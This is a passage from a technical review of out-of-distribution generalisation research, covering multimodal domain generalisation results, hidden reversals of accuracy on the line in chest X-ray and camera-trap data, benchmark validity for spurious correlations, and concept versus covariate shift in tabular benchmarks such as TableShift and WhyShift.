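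- Recognising actions. EPIC-Kitchens has 10,094 clips of eight actions, such as cutting and pouring, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint in three kitchens. HAC has 3,381 clips of seven actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters.
- Diagnosing motor faults. HUST Motor has vibration and sound recordings of motors in six states of health, and the domains are four rotation speeds.
- Judging sentiment. Two English datasets and one Chinese one contain video, sound and transcripts of people speaking, and each dataset is a domain.

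Dong and colleagues compared ERM with eight methods designed for multimodal data, using the same data splits, networks and optimisers for all nine. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random combinations of settings, chose the settings that did best on validation data from the training domains, and retrained with them using two more random seeds. They trained 7,402 networks across 95 combinations of training and test domains.

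### One method on four tests

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation for Multi-Modal Domain Generalization*, introduced one of these methods, MBCD. It addresses a network's tendency to rely on whichever input it learns from fastest, often video, and neglect the others. During training, MBCD compares the network's confidence when using each input alone. If r is the average ratio of its confidence on one input to its confidence on the others, MBCD leaves that input out with probability

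tanh(max(r − 1, 0)).

An input with r = 1.5 is therefore missing about 46% of the time, which forces the network to learn from the other inputs. MBCD also keeps a running average of the network's weights and trains the network to match the averaged copy's predictions.

Wang and colleagues tested MBCD on EPIC-Kitchens and HAC and concluded that it consistently outperformed existing methods. The results from Dong and colleagues, in per cent, cover two more tasks. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on data from the test domain.

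| Test | ERM | MBCD | Best method | Trained on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and sound | 59.78 | 64.87 | 64.87 (MBCD) | 71.05 |
| HAC, video and sound | 68.93 | 70.17 | 70.95 (MOOSA) | 92.81 |
| HUST Motor, vibration and sound | 69.90 | 69.14 | 78.23 (MOOSA) | 99.87 |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.63 | 62.34 | 66.60 (MOOSA) | 75.22 |

MBCD came first of nine methods on kitchens, last on motors and eighth on sentiment, and a developer could not have predicted the two low rankings from the kitchen results. On motors it scored less than a point below ERM overall. The gap came from one rotation speed, at which it was 6.5 points behind, and at the other three it matched ERM or did slightly better. The loss on sentiment came mainly from transfer to the Chinese dataset, where it scored 57.8% and ERM scored 63.9%.

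Even on kitchens, how far MBCD beats the ERM baseline depends on who trained the baseline. Using video, sound and optical flow (a record of how each part of the picture moves), Wang and colleagues report 67.6% for MBCD and 50.6% for ERM, a gain of 17 points. Dong and colleagues got almost the same score for MBCD, 67.3%, but 63.0% for ERM, a gain of 4.3 points. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMDG-Bench*, a separate benchmark with the same name, report 62.0% for a similar baseline. Most of the original gain therefore seems to come from an unusually weak ERM baseline.

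### Whether the gains are marginal

Dong and colleagues report ten comparisons with several training domains: four combinations of inputs for each of the two action datasets, one for motors and one for sentiment. In four of the ten, the best method beat ERM by more than five points, including by 8.3 on motors. These results fit poorly with the paper's summary, which says that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM.

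The best method varied between comparisons, so picking each winner after the fact exaggerates the gain a developer could expect. But three methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons. MOOSA, which adds training tasks such as reconstructing one input from another, beat ERM by 3.5 points on average. Eight of the ten comparisons use the same two sets of clips, so this is weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons would be, but it is hard to reconcile with the statement that ERM frequently matches or outperforms recent methods.

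Other results from the same study suggest more modest gains. On HAC with video and sound, MOOSA's lead of 2.0 points is about as large as the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of 1.3 points for MOOSA and 1.6 for ERM. The top three methods there were within a point of each other. The standard deviations also exclude variation from the hyperparameter search, which Dong and colleagues, unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, did not repeat.

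The type of network mattered more. When Dong and colleagues replaced the video and sound networks with transformers and retested ERM and four other methods, MBCD's lead over ERM on the kitchens dataset shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7. On HAC, MBCD and MOOSA both fell below ERM. MBCD's gains with the original networks are therefore weak evidence that it works better than ERM in general.

ERM may also have had a disadvantage in tuning. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that ten trials may not find a method's best settings, but argue that this affects all nine methods equally. However, their published search ranges list settings for each of the eight special methods and none for ERM. If ERM had nothing to tune, the search could help only the other methods, and the true gains may be smaller than reported. On the other hand, the researchers had little reason to play down the special methods, since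 members of the team had developed four of them, including MOOSA.

"Marginal" is therefore too strong a word for the main results, but about right for the results with transformers. The evidence better supports the claim that no method wins everywhere. The ranking also changes when the inputs are degraded. With blurred video on HAC, SimMMDG fell from second place to seventh, while MOOSA stayed first.

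Zhan and colleagues conclude more favourably that adding domain-generalisation techniques brings consistent gains. They kept the method for merging the inputs fixed and compared ERM alone with ERM plus each of four techniques. On the kitchen data, with the techniques applied before the inputs were merged, ERM alone scored 66.3% with an older type of network, and adding a technique gave scores between 66.3% and 67.0%. With transformers, the best techniques added 2.7 points.

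In their other task, telling real faces from photographs and masks, whether MMD helped depended on whether it was applied before or after merging the inputs. They measure error as the average of two rates, the share of fakes accepted and the share of real faces rejected. Applying MMD after merging cut this error from 19.1% to 14.4%, but applying it before merging raised it from 18.7% to 22.5%.

### The distance left to cover

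A model trained on the test domain gives a rough idea of what is achievable there, so a method's gain can be measured as a share of the gap between ERM and that model. On kitchens with video and sound, the gap was 11.3 points, and MBCD closed 45% of it. The best method closed 28% of the gap on motors, 10% on sentiment and 8% on HAC. The gap on HAC was 24 points, so a five-point gain would close a much smaller share of it than on kitchens.

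On HAC, a large general-purpose CLIP model with no training on the dataset averaged 91.1%. On the clips of humans it did slightly better than the model trained on them, so the latter is not a strict upper limit. CLIP's web training data probably included cartoons. On kitchens, the same CLIP model scored 33.0% and the better of two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 39.7%, both far below ERM's 59.8%. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

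Adding training domains helped more than any of the special methods. With video and sound, moving from one training kitchen to two raised ERM's accuracy by 8.5 points, from 51.3% to 59.8%, while switching to MBCD added 5.1. On HAC, a second training domain added 7.4 points and the best method added 2.0. Dong and colleagues advise practitioners to look for one more source of data before they look for a better method. The advice is sensible, but a second domain also brings more clips, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The most striking gain, from 42.6% to 69.9% on motors, came from adding two speeds to the training data, not one.

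Dong and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings they tested. They tested no search or generation tasks, and their main robustness tests covered only two kinds of damage to video and sound. They also note that using the same networks for every method may favour some methods, and the results with transformers suggest that it did.

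## Chest X-rays and camera traps: failures hidden by the average

Models with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers have concluded from this that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice, because if the best models on ID data owed their lead to such correlations, they should do worse than others on OOD data.

This argument fails if the better models lose accuracy on some OOD images and gain more on the others. Suppose that model A is right on 80% of ID images and model B on 90%, but B relies on a shortcut that is misleading on 30% of the OOD images. On those images, A scores 60% and B scores 45%. On the other 70%, A scores 80% and B scores 92%. B then has the higher OOD average, 77.9% against 74.0%, although it is 15 points worse on 30% of the images.

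In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such images in six datasets, five of which belong to DomainBed or WILDS.

### How OODSelect finds a reversal

Their method, OODSelect, has four steps:

1. Train many models on the same ID data, varying the type of network, the pretraining and the hyperparameters, and measure each model's accuracy on held-out ID data. The number of models ranged from 710 to 4,200 per dataset.
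2. Test every model on every OOD image. Record Z_ij = 1 if model i classifies image j correctly and 0 if it does not.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S images on which ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest correlation across models.
4. Calculate the correlation on those images again, using models that played no part in the search.

If s_j is 1 for images in the subset and 0 for the rest, model i's accuracy on the subset is (1/S) Σ_j s_j Z_ij. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, and adjusts the values step by step to minimise

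corr(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)²,

with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term penalises subsets of the wrong size. The search uses no information about what the images show, only which models got them right.

The chest X-ray models had to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. They were trained on four public collections, and the OOD images came from a fifth, collected at a single institution. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 OOD images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. The camera-trap models were trained to recognise ten kinds of animal at three locations, and the OOD photographs came from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 OOD photographs and −0.77 over a subset of 1,000.

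For each OOD set, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, which Salaudeen and colleagues count as a reversal. The table uses their full list of results, so the correlation for the 55,000 X-rays is −0.46 instead of −0.60. VLCS contains photographs of five kinds of object, drawn from four older datasets.

| OOD set | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
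|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

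A few models with extreme scores can distort an ordinary correlation but have little effect on a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. Salaudeen and colleagues report that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. This holds for the X-rays and the comments, but the rank correlation is positive on PACS and one of the hospitals, and only −0.22 on the 1,000 camera-trap photographs.

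The size of a reversed subset overstates how many images the better models do worse on. Suppose the better models score ten points lower than other models on 30 of 100 images, the same on 50 and higher on 20. Across the 30 and the 50 together, they score 3.75 points lower on average, so all 80 can form a reversed subset even though only 30 cause the reversal. The largest reversed subset includes as many harmless images as it can without cancelling the reversal. For the X-rays, the correlation weakened from −0.99 at 30,000 images to −0.83 at 50,000 and −0.02 at 60,000.

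Even so, if better models do no better on 55,000 of the X-rays, nearly all of their advantage on the full set must come from the other 16,433, less than a quarter of the total. The correlation doesn't show how much accuracy they lose on the 55,000, because it measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep.

### Whether the search creates its own result

One objection to OODSelect is that it looks for negative correlations, and with tens of thousands of images to choose from, some subset will show almost any pattern by chance.

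Using separate models in the fourth step addresses part of this problem. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the reported correlations. A pattern that arose from accidents in the first group's errors should disappear in the last. But similar models, such as a ResNet-50 in one group and a ResNet-152 in the other, may make the same mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with whole families of networks assigned to either the search or the test, such as ResNets to the search and transformers to the test. This changed the strength of the correlation, but the X-ray reversal remained. The X-rays are their strongest case, so weaker reversals might not survive the same check.

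OODSelect searches for specific images, so testing its selection on new models cannot show that the result extends to new images. A hospital could not use OODSelect alone to tell which of its next thousand patients belong to the affected group. It would need a description of the group, which researchers could then test on X-rays not used in the search.

Salaudeen and colleagues also compared their subsets with two alternatives of the same size. A random choice of 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, so the smaller sample size does not cause the reversal. The images that models most often got wrong usually gave correlations near zero, which they take as evidence that OODSelect does not simply pick difficult or mislabelled images. This evidence is weak for small subsets, because good and bad models cannot differ on an image that every model gets wrong. At one Camelyon17 hospital, the 2,500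 hardest images had a correlation of −0.48, not far from the −0.61 of OODSelect's subset.

Mislabelled test images deserve more attention because they can produce a reversal without any spurious correlation. In a two-class task, a model that is right on 90% of images will agree with only 10% of the wrong labels, while a model that is right on 80% will agree with 20%, so the better model scores lower on the mislabelled images.

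Another result in the study counts against this explanation for the X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which had not trained specifically on the ID data. The models that did better on the ID X-rays also did better on the selected ones, with a correlation of 0.94. If most of the selected labels were wrong, the better of these models should have done worse on the selected X-rays too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this does not prove vision-language models are robust, because both sets of images may have been unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

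The best evidence for a real shortcut would be a feature that the selected images share. In the camera-trap data, the selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out look more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. This is consistent with models relying on daylight scenes, but there are only a few examples. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, and found the answers unreliable. The suggestions included "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, which contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people.

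The X-rays come with medical records, which allow a better check. The selected subset differed significantly from the full set in patients' sex and race, in how often medical devices were visible, and in how often patients had certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68% in the subset, 61% overall). These percentages must refer to only some of the images, since 39% of the subset had no abnormality. A seven-point difference is modest support for the study's statement that better models did worse on patients with such conditions. Calculating the correlation for those patients alone would test that statement directly.

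Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, but this is expected when the same models guide each search, so the overlap reveals more about the method than about the images. Choosing the images that look least like the training data, as measured by CLIP's features, did not produce the same reversals. With ten PACS images, the correlation was 0.52 with that approach and −0.48 with OODSelect. Unfamiliar appearance alone therefore does not explain which images OODSelect chooses.

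At least for the X-rays, the evidence is strong that a positive correlation can hide a large group of images on which better models do worse. The evidence about the cause is weaker. One version of the study's abstract says the positive correlation is "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples. The version Salaudeen and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference says it "can be" one, which fits the results better.

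Salaudeen and colleagues disagree with researchers who hold that a correlation that helps across a whole OOD set is not spurious. They argue that social biases, such as the association between occupation and gender, can be present in both the training and the test data. A model that relies on these biases will score well on average but still perform poorly for people who do not fit the pattern.

### What a test needs in order to expose a shortcut

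*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most OOD test sets cannot reveal a reliance on spurious correlations, because the correlations do not change in a way that hurts the models. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of this reliance in a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients in its training images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. If patients at a second hospital also have their tubes in, the model will pass the test there and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

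Using data from a new hospital is therefore not enough to make a test valid. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, states that outside the training distribution, the spurious correlation must either reverse or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

A simulation by Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, makes this concrete. The quantity to predict, y, depends on a stable feature x and a set of other features r:

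y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where a and b are fixed and s sets the strength and direction of the link with r. In training, s = 1. When s was also 1 in the test, a model that used all the features beat one that used only x. When s was −1, the model that used only x did better.

The same equation shows how weak the link has to become. Suppose that x and r are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1 and b·r has variance V. Take a group of models that have all learned a correctly but give b·r different weights w, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (the weight that fits the training data best). Their mean squared errors are

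ID: 1 + (1 − w)²V

OOD: 1 + (s − w)²V.

ID error falls as w rises from 0 to 1. If s is still 1 in the test, OOD error falls too, which is the pattern behind accuracy on the line. If s is zero or negative, OOD error rises with w, so the models that do best on ID data do worst on OOD data. If s is between 0 and 1, OOD error falls until w reaches s and then rises. A model with w = 1 does worse than one with w = 0 only if (s − 1)² > s², which requires s to be below one half. If the link keeps 70% of its strength in the test, the model that relies on it still does better.

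Colored MNIST, the set of coloured digits in DomainBed, meets the condition by design. In two of its domains, colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time, and in the third it points to the wrong label 90% of the time. A classifier that used only colour would score 90%, 80% and 10%. In experiments from *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), standard methods did well in the first two domains and badly in the third. Adding another training domain in which colour usually matched the label did not solve the problem, but adding one in which it usually pointed to the wrong label brought accuracy in the worst domain much closer to the rest.

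Few natural datasets behave like this. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined leading OOD datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. They call these datasets "misspecified" as tests of robustness to spurious correlations. Stanford HAI reports that they advise researchers to prioritise benchmarks without accuracy on the line and not to average results across datasets. They also suggest building new benchmarks from events that disrupt existing associations, such as a pandemic.

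"Misspecified" is a fair description only for that purpose. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already separated shifts that bring new kinds of input from shifts that change a correlation, and *Spawrious* (2023) points out that WILDS does not deliberately build in spurious correlations. In the FMoW satellite images in WILDS, for example, the associations between region and land use do not reverse. This is not a problem for a developer who wants to know which model will do best on next year's satellite images, but it makes the test a poor basis for claiming that a model ignores the region.

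Accuracy on the line, or its absence, is also an imperfect sign of whether a benchmark is suitable. The models in the calculation above differ only in how much they rely on r. Real models also differ in how well they have learned the stable features, and if those differences are large, better models can score higher on OOD data even though the shortcut harms all of them. The pattern can also break down for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, as it did when researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. A benchmark designer therefore still has to identify the association in question and check that it changes.

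One of the two papers finds that popular benchmarks lack harmful shifts in spurious correlations, while the other finds such shifts in subsets of the same benchmarks. These findings can both be true if the harmful cases are too few, or too mildly affected, to determine the average.

### Noisy labels can reverse the pattern too

Sanyal and colleagues identified another way that better ID accuracy can accompany worse OOD accuracy, involving wrong labels in the training data rather than the test data.

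They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW with an added correlation between region and land use, and tested them on the original WILDS test images. ID and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated when each training label had a 50% chance of corruption and the networks trained until they had memorised every label. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive when the networks had not memorised all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. On Colored MNIST, the correlation turned negative only at the higher noise levels.

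To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details that have nothing to do with the right answer. Sanyal and colleagues analyse this for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. They assume that the shift changes only irrelevant features and tends to push against the classifier's weights. For an input that the classifier puts in the positive class, the probability that the shift flips the prediction is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

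Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here k is the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ is the average strength of the push, σ is the spread of the shift and C is the highest total that any input receives. The result applies when C is at most τγk. With τ = M = 0.1, γ = σ = 1 and C = 5, a classifier that uses 60 irrelevant features will change its prediction at least 57% of the time. With 100, it will almost always change its prediction.

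When some labels are wrong, more training data can lower a model's accuracy out of distribution. At a fixed noise rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and a model that memorises them relies on more irrelevant features. In simulations with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that adding data raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

A 50% noise rate is extreme, and stopping training before the model memorises the errors avoids the reversal. The experiments are therefore better evidence that noise can cause a reversal than that it often does. Sanyal and colleagues also found that the added spurious correlation did not cause a reversal without noise. This is consistent with the calculation above if the link between region and land use is weaker in the original test images but not reversed.

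### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

Which training method looks best depends on the benchmark, even among benchmarks designed to contain spurious correlations. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, but second from last on NICO++, the photographs sorted by background. Results on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and averaging them would have hidden the disagreement.

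Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark of this kind. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is no failure to correct. Different methods should get different scores. The benchmark should also rank methods in roughly the same order as other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train the same network twice, once by ERM and once with extra weight on small groups, and compare how well the two versions predict the correct labels for the worst group:

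K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model)].

A high K means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K depends both on how often a background and a label occur together and on how easily the network can learn each of them. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and NICO++ a K of −0.47, so they appear to test different things even though both involve backgrounds.

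ImageNetBG, another test of reliance on backgrounds, failed all three requirements. ERM's accuracy hardly varied between its groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, so the benchmark had no real worst group. Waterbirds tied for first on the third requirement, partly because the comparison included Citybirds, a near-copy that Bell and colleagues had built with urban and rural backgrounds. Two versions of the same task are likely to agree even if neither is a good guide to other problems.

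Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer with a new dataset calculate K and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. They tested this on eight datasets against Group DRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Choosing by the closest benchmark gave higher worst-group accuracy on six of the eight, but the average gain was only about 0.3 points because it did 3.6 points worse on one dataset. Choosing the method with the best average over only the benchmarks that met the requirements worked better on average. This selected a simpler method, which resamples the training data to balance the groups and beat Group DRO by about 0.8 points on average over the same eight datasets.

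K can also indicate that spurious correlations are the wrong problem to work on. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, and vision models do worse on the photographs from non-Western regions. Dollar Street has a low K, which suggests that spurious correlations are not the main reason for this gap. Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed to remove them would do much to close it.

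## Tabular records and materials data: which kind of shift a test contains

Two out-of-distribution tests can pose very different problems. In tables of records, the inputs may resemble the training data while the correct answers for them have changed. In materials science, a test may leave a whole chemical element out of the training data and still contain few materials that differ much from those the model was trained on.

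### TableShift

Banks, hospitals and governments keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each person or event and a column for each recorded fact. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from public data. Like WILDS, TableShift includes only shifts that significantly affect a well-tuned standard model. The table lists six of the tasks.

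| What the model predicts | What differs between training and test | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
| Whether a borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | −22.6 |
| Whether a person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Whether a child has high levels of lead in the blood | Household poverty | −5.1 |
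| Whether a person voted for US president | Region | −2.6 |
| Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, and none consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three widely used methods that combine many decision trees. Methods designed for robustness had smaller drops in performance under shift, but only because they did worse on in-distribution data.

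Across all tasks and models, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. This is weaker evidence for accuracy on the line than it seems, because it pools 15 tasks. Some tasks are easy both ID and OOD and others are hard on both, which would produce a correlation even if the models with higher ID accuracy on each task did no better than the others OOD.

The drop in accuracy tended to be larger where the proportion of "yes" answers had changed more (a correlation of 0.71), yet methods designed for label shift did not remove it. One possible reason is that a change in this proportion can be a symptom of something else. The proportion is

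P(Y = yes) = Σ P(x) P(Y = yes | x),

so it can change because the inputs have changed, because the relation between inputs and answers has changed, or both.

### Splitting a drop in two

Liu, Wang and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). Let P be the distribution in the place where the model was trained and Q the distribution in the new place. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's error rates in the two places for people with inputs x.

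This comparison works only for inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The rise in error then splits into three parts, where E_S is an average over inputs drawn from S:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

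The middle part compares the same inputs in both places, so it measures concept shift. The other two measure the effect of changed inputs. To estimate all three, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which place each row came from, and give more weight to rows whose origin is hard to predict.

Suppose that a model predicts from occupation alone whether someone earns more than $50,000, and that everyone is a clerk or a manager.

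| | Clerks | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers, home state | 80% | 20% |
| Share of workers, new state | 20% | 80% |
| Earn over $50,000, home state | 10% | 70% |
| Earn over $50,000, new state | 10% | 40% |

The model learns to predict "no" for clerks and "yes" for managers. It misclassifies 10% of clerks in both states, but 30% of managers in the home state and 60% in the new one. Its overall error rises from 14% to 50%.

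The shared distribution is half clerks and half managers, because p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) is 0.16 for both. On that mix, the error is 20% with the home state's incomes and 35% with the new state's. In percentage points, the split is

50 − 14 = (20 − 14) + (35 − 20) + (50 − 35) = 6 + 15 + 15.

Concept shift accounts for 15 of the 36 points, or 42%, and changed inputs for the other 21.

This percentage depends on the mix used for the comparison. If the two sets of incomes were compared on the home state's mix, concept shift would account for 17% of the rise, and on the new state's mix it would account for 67%. Cai and colleagues report that other definitions of the shared distribution made little difference to their conclusions in practice, but a finding that concept shift caused "more than half" of a drop is still approximate.

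### How common concept shift was in WhyShift

WhyShift has 22 settings built from five datasets. Three come from US census surveys and cover income, moving house and public health insurance. The other two cover traffic accidents and taxi rides. In most settings, Liu and colleagues trained models on data from one state, city or year and tested them on data from others.

They looked closely at seven settings, which contain 169 pairs of a training place and a test place. Concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The table shows one pair from each setting. The last column gives the R² of a linear fit between accuracy in the two places across 22 methods, with 200 hyperparameter combinations each.

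| Task and shift | Drop (points) | Due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
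| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last shift artificially by changing the mix of ages within California. Accuracy on the line held fairly well when changed inputs caused most of the drop, but poorly when concept shift did. However, the taxi data had the most concept shift but not the weakest fit. Liu and colleagues used raw accuracies, so their R² values are not directly comparable with those Miller and colleagues obtained on probit axes.

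The full list of settings includes pairs where performance dropped by more than five points. Among these, concept shift caused most of the drop in 255 of the 283 pairs of states in the three census tasks. But changed inputs caused most of the drop in all four comparisons between years, and in most of the accident comparisons that started from California, Florida or Minnesota. The evidence for concept shift therefore comes mainly from US census data, where the pairs reuse the same states many times.

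*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift, which tests shifts between domains, with TabReD, a benchmark whose makers argue that tabular data should be split by time. If the difference between place and time in WhyShift holds more widely, splits by domain and splits by time would often test different problems.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025) is a version of the WhyShift study extended to eight datasets and 45 methods. Concept shift was again the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

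Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between concept shift and the drops in TableShift. The two benchmarks use different domains and measures, so both findings could be right, as the move from California to Puerto Rico illustrates. In the census sample, 41% of workers in California earned over $50,000, compared with 11% in Puerto Rico. In TableShift's analysis, this would count as a large change in the proportion of "yes" answers, while the split above attributes most of the lost accuracy to concept shift.

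### Why a better method cannot repair concept shift

A model gives the same answer for the same inputs wherever it is used. In the example of clerks and managers, the best answer for a manager is "yes" in the home state and "no" in the new one, so no model that uses only occupation can be best in both. Switching to "no" would lower the error in the new state from 50% to 34%, but raise it at home from 14% to 22%. Nothing in the home state's data shows that the switch is needed, so a larger network or a different training objective would not help.

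Liu and colleagues use relative regret to measure how much worse a model does because it was trained in a different place. It is the model's error in the new place divided by the lowest error that the same type of model could achieve there, minus one. In the example, this is 0.50/0.34 − 1, or 47%. Relative regret was small for demographic splits that earlier studies had often used, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women, so testing on those splits provides little evidence of how well methods handle strong concept shift.

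Adding information to the data can help when changing the method cannot. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between inputs and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. They guessed that English mattered in these jobs, so they added a column from the census survey recording how well each person spoke it. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. A plausible explanation is that California also has workers with limited English, so the model could learn what they tend to earn. With this column, much of the concept shift became a covariate shift. The same column did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota.

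Adding labelled data from Puerto Rico to the training data also helped. Accuracy rose more when the added data came from 250 of the people most affected than when it came from 250 people chosen at random. Liu and colleagues present the case as an illustration rather than a rigorous test.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that unrecorded factors often affect both the inputs and the answer, and that the relation between the two changes when those factors vary from place to place. In one simulation, the answer rose with the input within every place but fell in the pooled data. A standard linear model learned the wrong direction, and IRM and Group DRO behaved similarly. Adding a column that carried information about the hidden factor improved predictions. This may also explain why, in earlier work that Reddy and colleagues cite, models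 did better on 16 tabular datasets with all the columns than with only those believed to cause the outcome.

For the same reason, findings from image tests may not carry over to tables. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the image contains most of what determines the label, and a photograph of a bobcat gets the same label whichever camera took it. A census row leaves out much of what determines a person's income. Concept shift can occur in images too, for instance when different experts mark lesions on brain scans. But the advice to choose the model with the best ID accuracy, which worked well for ImageNetV2, is riskier for tables that lack important columns.

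### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models are recent competitors to tree-based methods. Developers pretrain them on very many tables, most of them artificial. The models then read the labelled rows of a new table and predict the missing labels without further training. Pretraining may teach them useful general patterns, but it cannot teach them how incomes differ in a place the new table does not cover.

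*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. Among seven methods, CatBoost had an average rank of 2.0, XGBoost 2.25 and TabPFN v2 4.25. TabPFN v2 came closer to XGBoost under covariate shift than under concept shift. This fits the argument above, but the two kinds of shift were tested on different datasets, so some other difference between the datasets may explain it.

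More recent models also do worse under shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including TabPFN v3, on up to three TableShift tasks. Models that did better on ID data also tended to do better on OOD data, but none showed a consistent advantage in robustness. The study included no tree-based methods, so it does not show whether the newer models now outperform them.

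In TableShift, the loan task lost over four times as much accuracy as the lead task, but when Loza and colleagues measured AUC instead, the lead task had the larger drop. AUC measures ranking, so it does not depend on the proportion of people who repay their loans. Much of the lost accuracy on loans may therefore come from a change in that proportion. This evidence is weak, because the in-distribution test set for loans had only 278 people.

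*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found that the effect of shift on two recent models ranged from catastrophic to benign across 14 datasets. It therefore tries to detect harmful shifts rather than every change in the inputs, since many alarms would otherwise be unnecessary.

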